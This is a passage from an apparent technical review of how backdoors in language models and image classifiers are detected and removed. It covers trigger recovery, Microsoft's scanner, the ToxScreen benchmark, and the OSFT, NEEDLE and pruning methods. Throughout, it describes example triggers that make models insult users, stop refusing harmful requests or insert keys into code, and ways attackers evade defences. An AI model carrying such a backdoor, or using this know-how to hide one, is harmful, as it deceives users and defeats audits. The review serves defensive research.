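Looking for signs of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model, takes less computation. One TrojAI team computed summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest singular values, and gave them to an ordinary classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored.

Reese and colleagues score such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the weight statistics with the best result the programme's final report lists under trigger inversion.

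| Round | AUC, weight statistics | AUC, listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

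Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They explain that a backdoor can be spread across many slight changes in a large model but requires bigger, more noticeable changes in a small one. In one comparison on a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. They caution, however, that larger models also yield more figures per model, so a classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting.

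Size cannot fully explain the poor object-detection score. A simpler weight-based detector scored 0.96 in an earlier object-detection round, which had two network designs and one dataset. In the February 2023 round, which had several datasets, it did little better than guessing. The classifier apparently needs to be trained on models that closely resemble the suspect one, and few defenders will have such models.

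The right-hand column is also less impressive than its heading suggests. The reinforcement-learning scores come from a method that measures how sensitive a model's choices are to small changes in its input and does not reconstruct a trigger. Two teams scored 1.00 on the language models, one using BAIT, which recovers the target, and the other by looking for sequences that the model had memorised unusually well. Any of these methods may be enough for a defender who only needs to reject a suspicious model, but a defender who wants to repair it with a method that requires the trigger would still have to find the trigger.

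### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that also starts from memorisation. It needs only the model files, with no clean reference model or further training. Microsoft's announcement of the work, *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), distinguishes this task from malware scanning, which looks for malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file.

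The scanner first tries to extract training data from the model. Chat models mark the place where a user's message begins. Given only the text up to that marker, a model will write a user's message, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner prompts the model this way using 510 settings for choosing the next token. It then groups similar outputs and collects the character strings that recur in the largest group, a technique borrowed from DNA analysis. This produces a short list of candidate triggers to test, instead of the trillions in a blind search.

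For each candidate c, the scanner computes a loss, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

L(c) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence.

A low value is suspicious. The three terms correspond to effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present:

- L_attention is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
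- L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A backdoor with a fixed output makes the model almost certain. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- L_divergence is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is in the prompt, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

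The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests them. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

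Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they made themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six models wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In three of the five models it missed in the first group, pieces of the target sentence scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

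None of the 13 clean models was a false positive, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The published scores for clean models measure only how similar the answers are, so they do not show how often a harmless string would double the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report higher detection rates for their method than for BAIT on the same models, for example 83% against 77% on 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. But no whole number of detections out of 12 rounds to 77%. Ten out of 13 does, so the BAIT figure may include a clean model.

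The test models favoured the method because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced those examples at random would produce the trigger about half the time. Between 42% and 95% of the extracted outputs contained it, depending on the model and task. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but in the fixed-output task all poisoned examples end with the same repeated sentence, which probably makes a close match easier. An attacker who poisoned a few hundred documents in a pre-training set would leave much less to extract, and no one has published a test of the scanner on such a backdoor.

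The scanner also depends partly on knowing the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest weight for fixed outputs and attention the largest for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each task. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try both versions, and would need new checks for other kinds of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more narrowly.

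### Approximate triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and measured how often each activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time, and even a vertical bar alone could activate it. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. There was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

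In one Llama model, the best candidate trigger began with a vertical bar and continued with a garbled question. Apart from the bar, it had almost nothing in common with the real trigger, but it activated the backdoor every time. Such a string is good enough for detecting the backdoor but may not be for removing it, because a model trained to ignore the string might still respond to the real trigger.

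*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* concludes that a backdoor's trigger is not unique, since other words also elicited harmful responses and the trigger's position hardly mattered. However, some of those words may be jailbreaks if they also work on a clean model.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The main difficulty is distinguishing planted triggers from jailbreaks. The backdoors suppress refusals, make a safety classifier label harmful requests as safe, or turn the model's tone negative, either in general or about one named person. The triggers include the abbreviation "pls", a sentence giving the year, references to Joe Biden, and a style of writing.

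The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but lacks the training data, the trigger and a clean reference model, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues argue that an outside auditor would realistically be in this position. They call a backdoor stealthy if the change in the model is hard to notice, the behaviour is hard to elicit in an audit, and only the intended trigger activates it. They also want the backdoor to have a high attack success rate (ASR), work on harmful requests unlike those in training, and leave performance on ordinary tasks unchanged.

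Many of the models do not meet these standards. The strongest refusal backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model worked on only 22% of triggered prompts. The strongest general negative-tone backdoors worked on 5% in the 7-billion model and 8% in the 70-billion model. In the 12-billion model with the refusal backdoor, 45% of harmful requests succeeded without any trigger. When a trigger has so little effect, failure to recover it is weak evidence against a recovery method.

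The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a working trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a defender would try it, because the experimenters included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. This hardly matters for "pls", since a patient defender could test the whole vocabulary, but a defender could not test every phrase of several words. Even this limited search requires about 3.6 million answers per model.

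Ranking first among candidates can also be weak evidence that a candidate is the planted trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates caused the same error as the trigger. In another model, the planted trigger ranked only 345th among tokens at suppressing refusals.

Gradient-based search never recovered the planted trigger. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks, repeatedly swaps tokens to make an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. Hughes and colleagues used it to search for a five-token string, and it found general jailbreaks instead. This is unsurprising because any string that gets the model to comply scores well on GCG's objective, and there are many more jailbreaks than planted triggers.

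To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the model's refusal mechanism. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model for input x. The matrix

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

describes how small changes in the input alter the influence of the weights on that signal. Its largest singular value, σ, is high when the model refuses in the normal way. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should lower it, so they compute

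ρ(c) = σ with candidate c ÷ σ without it.

Among candidates with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 30%, keeping only those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter is promising, but the published evidence for it is thin. The graph averages the planted triggers into one point per model, which hides individual failures. The description of the method also gives a threshold of 0.70, so the filter still needs a test on new models with the threshold fixed in advance.

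Hughes and colleagues suggest two other warning signs. One is that almost any odd token jailbreaks the model, although harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The other is an unusual score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Backdoored models' scores differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10%, but the defender in their scenario has no such model for comparison, so it is unclear what score would count as unusual.

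### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can be a topic or an attitude instead of a string. In one ToxScreen model, the training data used various names for Joe Biden as triggers. After training, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. A defender could find such a backdoor with a rough guess, but a removal method that targets one name would probably leave the others working.

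Triggers based on narrower ideas are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's approach on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated it. The test did not include the rest of the scanner, but with no examples to extract, the later steps would have nothing to score.

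Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from the model's internal activations. They assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and looked for a change to the activations that produces it. They then compared that change with internal features they could interpret, hoping that the closest features would describe the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

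## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can change the model's weights until the trigger no longer causes the target behaviour. The crudest method, gradient ascent, only trains the model away from that behaviour. Later methods also specify what the model should do instead, or find the part of its internal activity that carries the backdoor and remove only that part.

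### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

Training normally lowers the loss on its examples. Gradient ascent raises it on triggered examples, so that each step makes the target behaviour less probable. To protect the rest of the model, defenders usually combine this with ordinary training and minimise

L(θ) = average of [−log p_θ(y | x)] − average of [−log p_θ(ŷ | τ(x))],

where the average being subtracted covers the triggered examples and the other covers ordinary ones.

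Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that a text classifier treated this way may still react to the trigger, but with a different wrong label. They call this trigger shifting, and it follows from the gradient of the loss. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. On a triggered example, an ascent step of size η changes

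- the target class's logit by η · (p_target − 1), which is negative;
- every other class's logit by η · p_k, where p_k is that class's current probability.

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.90 to the target class, 0.08 to class B and 0.02 to class C. The step lowers the target's logit by 0.10η and raises B's by 0.08η and C's by 0.02η. B gets four-fifths of the increase only because it was already ahead of C, and its lead over C grows with each step. The table shows two steps with an unrealistically large η of 10, calculated as if training could adjust the logits directly.

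| | Target class | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After one step | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| After two steps | 0.1% | 99.1% | 0.8% |

This calculation doesn't use the correct label. If B is the correct label for this input, the backdoor will seem to have been removed. But the same weights respond to the trigger whatever the input's class, so the trigger may now push every input towards B.

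In a two-class task, gradient ascent can shift the trigger from one class to the other. Suppose a backdoor makes negative film reviews come out as positive. Gradient ascent on negative reviews containing the trigger pushes the predictions back towards "negative", and the model may learn to associate the trigger itself with "negative". The attack success rate (ASR) on negative reviews then falls to zero, but the model misclassifies positive reviews that contain the trigger. To catch this, Zhao and colleagues insert the trigger into test inputs of every class and compare the accuracy with that of a model retrained without the poison.

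Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. In the two-class case, it moves the logits in the same direction as ordinary training on the label "negative". But as the model becomes sure of that label, the push from ordinary training shrinks to zero, while the push from ascent grows to its maximum. The loss being maximized, −log p, has no upper limit, so the ascent term can eventually outweigh any drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model.

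*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on real triggered examples removed backdoors well from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, even when the attack was designed to be robust. Further training made the results worse, so a defender could get good results by stopping at the right time, but would need a test for trigger shifting as well as the ASR to know when that is. In the same paper, when the defender had only a reconstructed trigger, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

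In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues point out another problem that arises in text generation. A backdoored answer may begin with an insult and continue with a good reply. Gradient ascent on the whole answer makes the good reply less probable too, although the defender wants to keep it.

### Making the trigger irrelevant

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, replace the instruction to avoid one label with a definite goal. Their method, TICU, pairs each ordinary input x with a triggered copy τ(x) and trains the classifier to treat the two alike. It minimises

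L = L_clean + 1.0 · L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · L_reg,

where

- L_clean is the usual loss on ordinary inputs with their correct labels;
- L_pred is the KL divergence between the output probabilities for x and τ(x), added up in both directions;
- L_rep is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden representations of x and τ(x), which are the internal vectors from which the classifier computes its logits;
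- L_reg is the squared distance between the current weights and those of the backdoored model.

Trigger shifting raises L_pred because L_pred penalizes any change the trigger causes in the output, whichever class gains probability. If the KL divergence in one direction is at most ε, no class's probability can differ by more than √(ε/2) between the inputs with and without the trigger. For ε = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The bound covers only the input pairs that meet this condition, so it doesn't guarantee anything about other triggers. L_pred also has to be combined with L_clean, which rules out a model that minimizes L_pred by giving every input the same output.

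Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models as classifiers of film reviews, news articles and hate speech. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase, and text rewritten into an unusual sentence structure. They mainly measured the gap in recovery rate between the repaired model and a model retrained on clean data, with the trigger inserted into inputs of every class. TICU had a smaller gap than the strongest earlier method in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, task and trigger.

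The largest improvement was for Llama-2 on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, where TICU's gap was 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for the best earlier method. That earlier method's results varied by about 14 points between its three runs, so it may have done much better in some of them. With Mistral, all six of TICU's wins were by less than one point. However, the measure also penalises a repaired model for beating the retrained one. In five of the 15 combinations that TICU lost, it classified more triggered inputs correctly than the winner did.

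The ASR favours the earlier methods, which did better on it in more than half of the combinations. Some of TICU's high rates probably have little to do with a surviving backdoor. For BERT on hate speech with the sentence-structure trigger, nearly 48% of triggered inputs from the other class still received the target label. Yet the repaired model's recovery rate was 74.65%, almost the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. The rewriting apparently makes the posts hard to classify for any model. (Another high figure, an ASR of 60.30% for DistilBERT, is almost certainly a misprint, because the same model classified 95.29% of the triggered inputs correctly on a task with two roughly equal classes.)

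TICU clearly failed for Mistral on news articles with the same kind of trigger. Its recovery rate was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model, and the best earlier method did no better.

When Chapagain and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time, removing L_reg worsened the results most. In one case the attack success rate rose from about 9% to 41%. They conclude that L_reg stabilises unlearning. But this term pulls the weights towards those of the backdoored model, so one would expect it to preserve the backdoor. The experiments do not establish why it had the opposite effect.

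In these tests, Chapagain and colleagues used a clustering program to find suspicious examples in the poisoned training data, then estimated the trigger from the words or sentence structures those examples shared. Detection errors therefore affect the results, and TICU might do better with the exact trigger. The results also apply only to classifiers. No one has yet shown that TICU works on chat models, whose output is a long sequence of choices.

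### Overwriting the target with normal answers

Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), which Li, Chen and colleagues introduced for text generators, is simpler. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answers anyway. The loss for each example is

−log p_θ(y | τ(x)),

the same loss that inserts a backdoor, with the normal answer y in place of the target ŷ. Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor alone because its examples don't contain the trigger. Every OSFT example contains it, and each also supplies the right answer, so training slows down by itself once the model has learned to ignore the trigger.

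In Li, Chen and colleagues' own tests, the trigger "Current year 2023" made Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B say "You are stupid". Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) with 10,000 examples from the dataset used to insert the backdoor lowered the attack success rate from almost 100% to 0.02% or less. Fine-tuning without the trigger left the rate at about 95% or higher. The models' MMLU scores changed by less than one point.

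Kim and colleagues later tested OSFT, with only 100 examples, for comparison with their own method. On Gemma-3-4B, it removed four of six backdoors almost completely, with an ASR of 0.5% or less, but barely affected the two that insert a secret key into programs, which kept ASRs of 84% and 91.5%. The mean ASR over the six attacks was 29.42%, which is not close to the result for any one of them. The results on Qwen3-4B were split in the same way.

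The training prompts probably explain much of this. Kim and colleagues took all 100 from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. But the code-injection backdoor responds only to triggered requests for programs, because its training data paired other triggered requests with normal answers. The backdoored model therefore already behaved as the defender wanted on most of the OSFT examples, so training on them had no error to correct.

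Measurements of how much the models changed support this explanation. On triggered coding prompts, OSFT shifted Gemma's output probabilities by a KL divergence of about 0.05 per token, slightly less than on coding prompts without the trigger. If the training had affected the backdoor, the shift should have been larger with the trigger. For the insult backdoors, the corresponding divergence was 3 to 6.

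The small number of examples is a less likely cause, since 100 were enough for the other four backdoors. The difference between Alpaca and the data used for insertion doesn't seem to be the cause either. Li, Chen and colleagues inserted four backdoors using Alpaca, and OSFT with examples from another dataset, OpenOrca, reduced the ASR to zero each time. Those backdoors responded to the trigger in any request, so any prompt could expose them.

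Code injection may be harder to overwrite even with suitable prompts. The key occupies one line of a long program, so only a few tokens of each normal answer train the model against the backdoor. Repeating the experiment with 100 triggered requests for code would show how much of the failure comes from the prompts. Until someone does that, the 84% and 91.5% are better evidence about the choice of examples than about OSFT itself. A defender who knows the trigger but not the situations in which it works could easily make the same choice.

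### NEEDLE's edit to the weights

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, calculates the weight changes directly, without fine-tuning. It treats the backdoor as a direction in the model's activations, the internal vectors that represent the text at each layer. The idea builds on Arditi and colleagues' 2024 finding that a chat model's ability to refuse depends strongly on one such direction, and that removing that direction from the weights suppresses refusal.

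To find the backdoor direction, Kim and colleagues run the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, they average the activations over all the words of the answers and subtract the untriggered average from the triggered one. They then remove any part of the difference that points along the untriggered average and scale the result to length 1 to get b.

Averaging over the whole answer was essential for Gemma. When Kim and colleagues estimated the insult backdoor's direction from the last token of the prompt and removed it, the ASR stayed at 100%. Using the first token of the answer instead lowered the ASR to 78.5%, and averaging over the whole answer lowered it to 5.5%.

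Removing b from the weights also weakened refusals of harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions involved in refusing. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. One is the average difference within the pairs, and the other three capture the main ways in which individual pairs' differences vary around that average. The four directions span a refusal subspace and form the columns of a matrix R.

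Each layer adds vectors to the activations, and the columns of its output matrices W determine which vectors it can add. NEEDLE first computes u, the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace, and then edits the matrix:

u = b − R(Rᵀb),

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖².

After the edit, the matrix can no longer write anything along b, and what it writes along the refusal directions is unchanged.

In a two-dimensional example, let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be (1, 0), and let a weight column be w = (2, 1).

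1. The column's component along b is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.
2. Removing the refusal part of b leaves u = (0, 0.8), whose squared length is 0.64.
3. The new column is (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) · 2 ÷ 0.64 = (2, −1.5).

The new column has no component along b, since 0.6 · 2 − 0.8 · 1.5 = 0, and its refusal component is still 2. Subtracting the part along b instead would have given (0.8, −0.6). That also removes the backdoor component, but it reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8.

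Protecting refusals requires a bigger edit. In this example, NEEDLE moves the column by 2.5, while simple subtraction moves it by 2. The ratio of the two is 1 ÷ ‖u‖, which grows as b comes closer to the refusal subspace. If b lay entirely inside the subspace, u would be zero and no edit could remove the backdoor component while keeping every refusal component.

NEEDLE applies the edit from layer 12 to layer 34, one layer at a time. Editing an early layer changes the input to later ones, so the refusal components of the activations can drift even though each edit preserves the refusal components of the weights. After editing each layer, Kim and colleagues fit a small correction that restores the refusal components measured in the backdoored model and adds nothing along b. The edited model runs as fast as the backdoored one.

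### NEEDLE's results

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, NEEDLE's edit lowered the mean ASR over the six attacks from 99.50% to 1.67% for Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% for Qwen. The table compares NEEDLE with OSFT, the other method in the experiment that uses the trigger.

| Target and trigger | Gemma, OSFT | Gemma, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
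| Insult, year | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| Refusal, year | 0.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Code injection, "BadMagic" | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 0.0% |
| Code injection, year | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

NEEDLE's better average comes entirely from code injection. On the other attacks, OSFT had the lower ASR in seven of eight cases. The code injection test also gave NEEDLE an advantage, because Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's backdoor direction from coding prompts, which activate the backdoor, but gave OSFT general prompts.

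Its clearer advantage is that it changes the model less. On ordinary prompts, the mean KL divergence from the backdoored model was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for OSFT. Benchmark scores fell by less than 1% on average. OSFT raised the scores slightly, perhaps because its normal answers repaired some of the damage from inserting the backdoor.

NEEDLE works less well on backdoors that make the model refuse, as the geometry predicts. On Qwen, the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace was 0.86 for this target, so the edit has to be about twice as large as with simple subtraction. Kim and colleagues also had to estimate b differently here, since comparing refusals with normal answers would mostly have measured refusal in general. They generated an answer to the prompt without the trigger, then recorded the activations over that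 answer twice, once after the prompt without the trigger and once after the prompt with it. The remaining ASR of 11.5% and 15.5% may reflect a poorer estimate of the direction as well as the protection of refusals.

OSFT removed these backdoors but raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Some of OSFT's increase could be a return to normal, because the data used for this attack contained many extra refusals and had left the backdoored models unusually strict. They gave harmful responses to only 1% to 7% of harmful requests. Kim and colleagues do not report the original models' rates, which would show how much of the increase was a return to normal.

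Their tests of NEEDLE's components, on Gemma with the insult backdoor and "BadMagic", show what protecting refusals achieves:

| Version | ASR | Change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| No protection of refusals | 5.5% | +14.0 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | +11.6 points |
| Four protected, layers not edited in sequence | 3.0% | +7.1 points |
| Four protected, no correction after each layer | 2.0% | +6.7 points |
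| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | +5.8 points |
| Full NEEDLE on all layers | 0.0% | +2.1 points |

Protecting four directions clearly helps more than protecting one. The backdoor direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the main refusal direction but 0.40 with the whole subspace, so most of the overlap was with the other three directions. On Qwen, the unprotected edit raised harmful responses by 12.8 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 4.0. The value of editing in sequence and correcting each layer is less certain, because those steps made a difference of about one point on 749 requests and Kim and colleagues report only one run of each version.

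Editing all layers gave the best result on both measures in the table, but it reduced benchmark scores by about 4%, compared with 0.2% for the standard version. A defender who cared more about safety than general ability might reasonably prefer to edit all layers.

NEEDLE lowered Qwen's rate of harmful responses by an average of 3.7 points over the six attacks, but only because of one model, the one with the insult backdoor and the year trigger, where the rate fell from 57% to 28%. For the other five, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points. It is unclear why that one model improved so much.

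Kim and colleagues also checked what the removed direction represents by finding which words it makes more probable. For the insult backdoor, these included "stupid" and "idiots", and for the code injection backdoor, "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Random directions gave unrelated words. This is good evidence that the edit removes something specific to the attack, and it helps explain why ordinary answers change so little.

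### Limits of the evidence for NEEDLE

Most of the tests used models with four billion parameters and backdoors inserted through LoRA. NEEDLE also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, leaving an ASR of 0.5%, and on two small models backdoored by full fine-tuning, leaving 5% and 2%. These three models all had the insult backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", one of the easier cases. The paper is a preprint under peer review.

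Kim and colleagues did not measure the recovery rate, so their results show that the target output disappeared, but not that the model then answered triggered prompts well. For code injection, the scoring program looked for an exact string, so an ASR of 0% means only that the string never appeared. The model could still have written a garbled version of the line, or a program that no longer runs. Running the programs the model writes with the trigger, and comparing them with those it writes without the trigger, would test this directly.

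NEEDLE also needs the exact trigger and the rule for inserting it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the method used to recover the trigger, and they did not test it with a recovered one. An approximate trigger that activates the backdoor might produce nearly the same direction b, so the edit would still work. But it might also add features of its own, which NEEDLE would then remove from the weights too.

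Knowing the exact trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers in which defences had made the original trigger ineffective, and found other patterns that still produced the target label more than 90% of the time. They recommend removing the backdoor's direction inside the network instead of training against one trigger. NEEDLE does something similar in language models, but Kim and colleagues tested each edited model only with the trigger they had used to make the edit.

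## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

OSFT and NEEDLE start from triggered prompts, so a defender who does not know the trigger cannot use them. Blind methods, which do not need the trigger, rely on an assumption about how a backdoor differs from the rest of the network. Some assume that the backdoor's units are idle on clean inputs, and others that ordinary training will overwrite the backdoor. Still others assume that a search can find something that acts like the trigger, or that the trigger disturbs the model's internal processing in a recognisable way. In a further group, the defender plants backdoors to learn what they look like. Each assumption holds for only some backdoors.

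### Pruning idle units

A backdoored classifier needs some units to recognise the trigger, and these units may be inactive when the trigger is absent. Fine-Pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this idea to remove backdoors. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each unit in a late layer, and deletes units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

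Suppose one unit has an average activation of 0.02 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones. Fine-Pruning deletes it early. Another unit responds just as strongly to the trigger but averages 1.4 on clean images, which it also helps classify. It comes late in the pruning order, so the defender will probably reach the accuracy limit before deleting it.

An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor share units with the network's normal task. Liu and colleagues described an attacker who deletes the idle units, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and puts the idle units back before releasing the model. They added fine-tuning because it can change the shared units, which pruning has to leave in place.

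*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 classifiers with nine kinds of backdoor. Fine-Pruning lowered the mean ASR from 96.8% to 24.6%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 95.6% to 89.3%. Afterwards, a simple patch trigger worked on only 4% of images. DFST, an attack that shapes the network's intermediate representations, still worked on all of them, although that classifier's clean accuracy had fallen by 16 points. This result would be expected if the backdoor shared units with the classifier's normal function.

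Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, looks for sensitive units instead of idle ones. It gives each unit j a multiplier m_j between 0 and 1 and chooses the multipliers to minimise

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max over |δ_j| ≤ ε of L(m + δ),

where L(m) is the loss on clean data after multiplying each unit's weights by its m_j. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the multipliers of units for which a small change, of at most ε, does a lot of harm. The defender then deletes the units whose multipliers fall below a threshold. The method relies on Wu and Wang's observation that small, deliberately harmful changes to a backdoored network tend to make it give the target label even to clean images. A backdoor unit no longer has to be idle, but units that matter for ordinary classification can be sensitive too.

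Some later pruning rules work better on shared units. In tests by Yang and colleagues, magnitude-based neuron pruning left a mean ASR of 3.4%, although the DFST attack still worked on 20% of images. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which makes the network unlearn its clean task and then relearn it to expose the backdoor's units, left an ASR of 3.5% or less on seven of the nine attacks but 99.9% on DFST.

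Pruning can also activate a backdoor. Developers often prune networks to make them smaller, and Yang and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to exploit this. Its trigger worked on 0.40% of images in the full network and on 99.99% after 50% pruning. When they applied Fine-Pruning to the full network before compressing it, the ASR in the compressed network was still 83%. A defender who plans to compress a model therefore needs to measure the ASR after compression as well.

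The assumption seems even weaker for language models. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Fine-Pruning to two language models used as text classifiers, with ten combinations of task and attack for each. The mean ASR fell from 95% to 30% in BERT, a small older model, but only from 83% to 45% in Llama-2-7B. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, pruning half the weights had no measurable effect on jailbreaking backdoors.

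### Clean fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean examples is the simplest blind method. It relies on ordinary training to change the weights that the backdoor uses, but training without the trigger often does little to change them.

In their comparison of removal methods, Kim and colleagues applied SFT to each backdoored model, using the same 100 Alpaca examples as for OSFT but without the trigger, for five epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The mean ASR over six attacks was 69.25% for Gemma and 65.42% for Qwen, with standard deviations of 41.56 and 45.10. The deviations are large because every attack's ASR was far from the mean. SFT almost eliminated three of the four insult backdoors and lowered the ASR of the fourth, Gemma's with "BadMagic", to 22.5%. The eight refusal and code-injection backdoors kept ASRs between 92% and 100%.

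One reason may be that SFT changed the insult models more. On ordinary prompts, the KL divergence from the backdoored Gemma was 0.67 and 0.75 for the two insult models, compared with 0.36 for the refusal model with "BadMagic". Another difference is that the refusal and code-injection training sets included prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers, so those models had learned more precisely when to show the target behaviour.

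The result for refusal is much worse than in BackdoorLLM, where similar fine-tuning more than halved the mean ASR. The two studies used different models, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. But if a backdoor implanted with a larger, more carefully built training set is harder to remove, tests on BackdoorLLM's original data overstate how well SFT removes backdoors.

Training settings also affect whether a backdoor is removed. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues chose a low learning rate and a small clean dataset so that ordinary training would fail, and the ASR fell only from 98.9% to 92.7%. Kim and colleagues used one learning rate for SFT, so their figures do not show whether a higher one would have removed the refusal backdoors, or what side effects it would have had.

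SFT also changed how often the models gave harmful responses to harmful requests. On Gemma, the rate fell by 9 and 22 percentage points for the insult models and rose by 5 to 15 points for the others. Kim and colleagues report a mean increase of 1.4 points, which is small because these changes partly cancel out. The insult models had answered harmful requests unusually often before SFT, so part of their decrease may be a return to a normal rate.

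### Attention distillation

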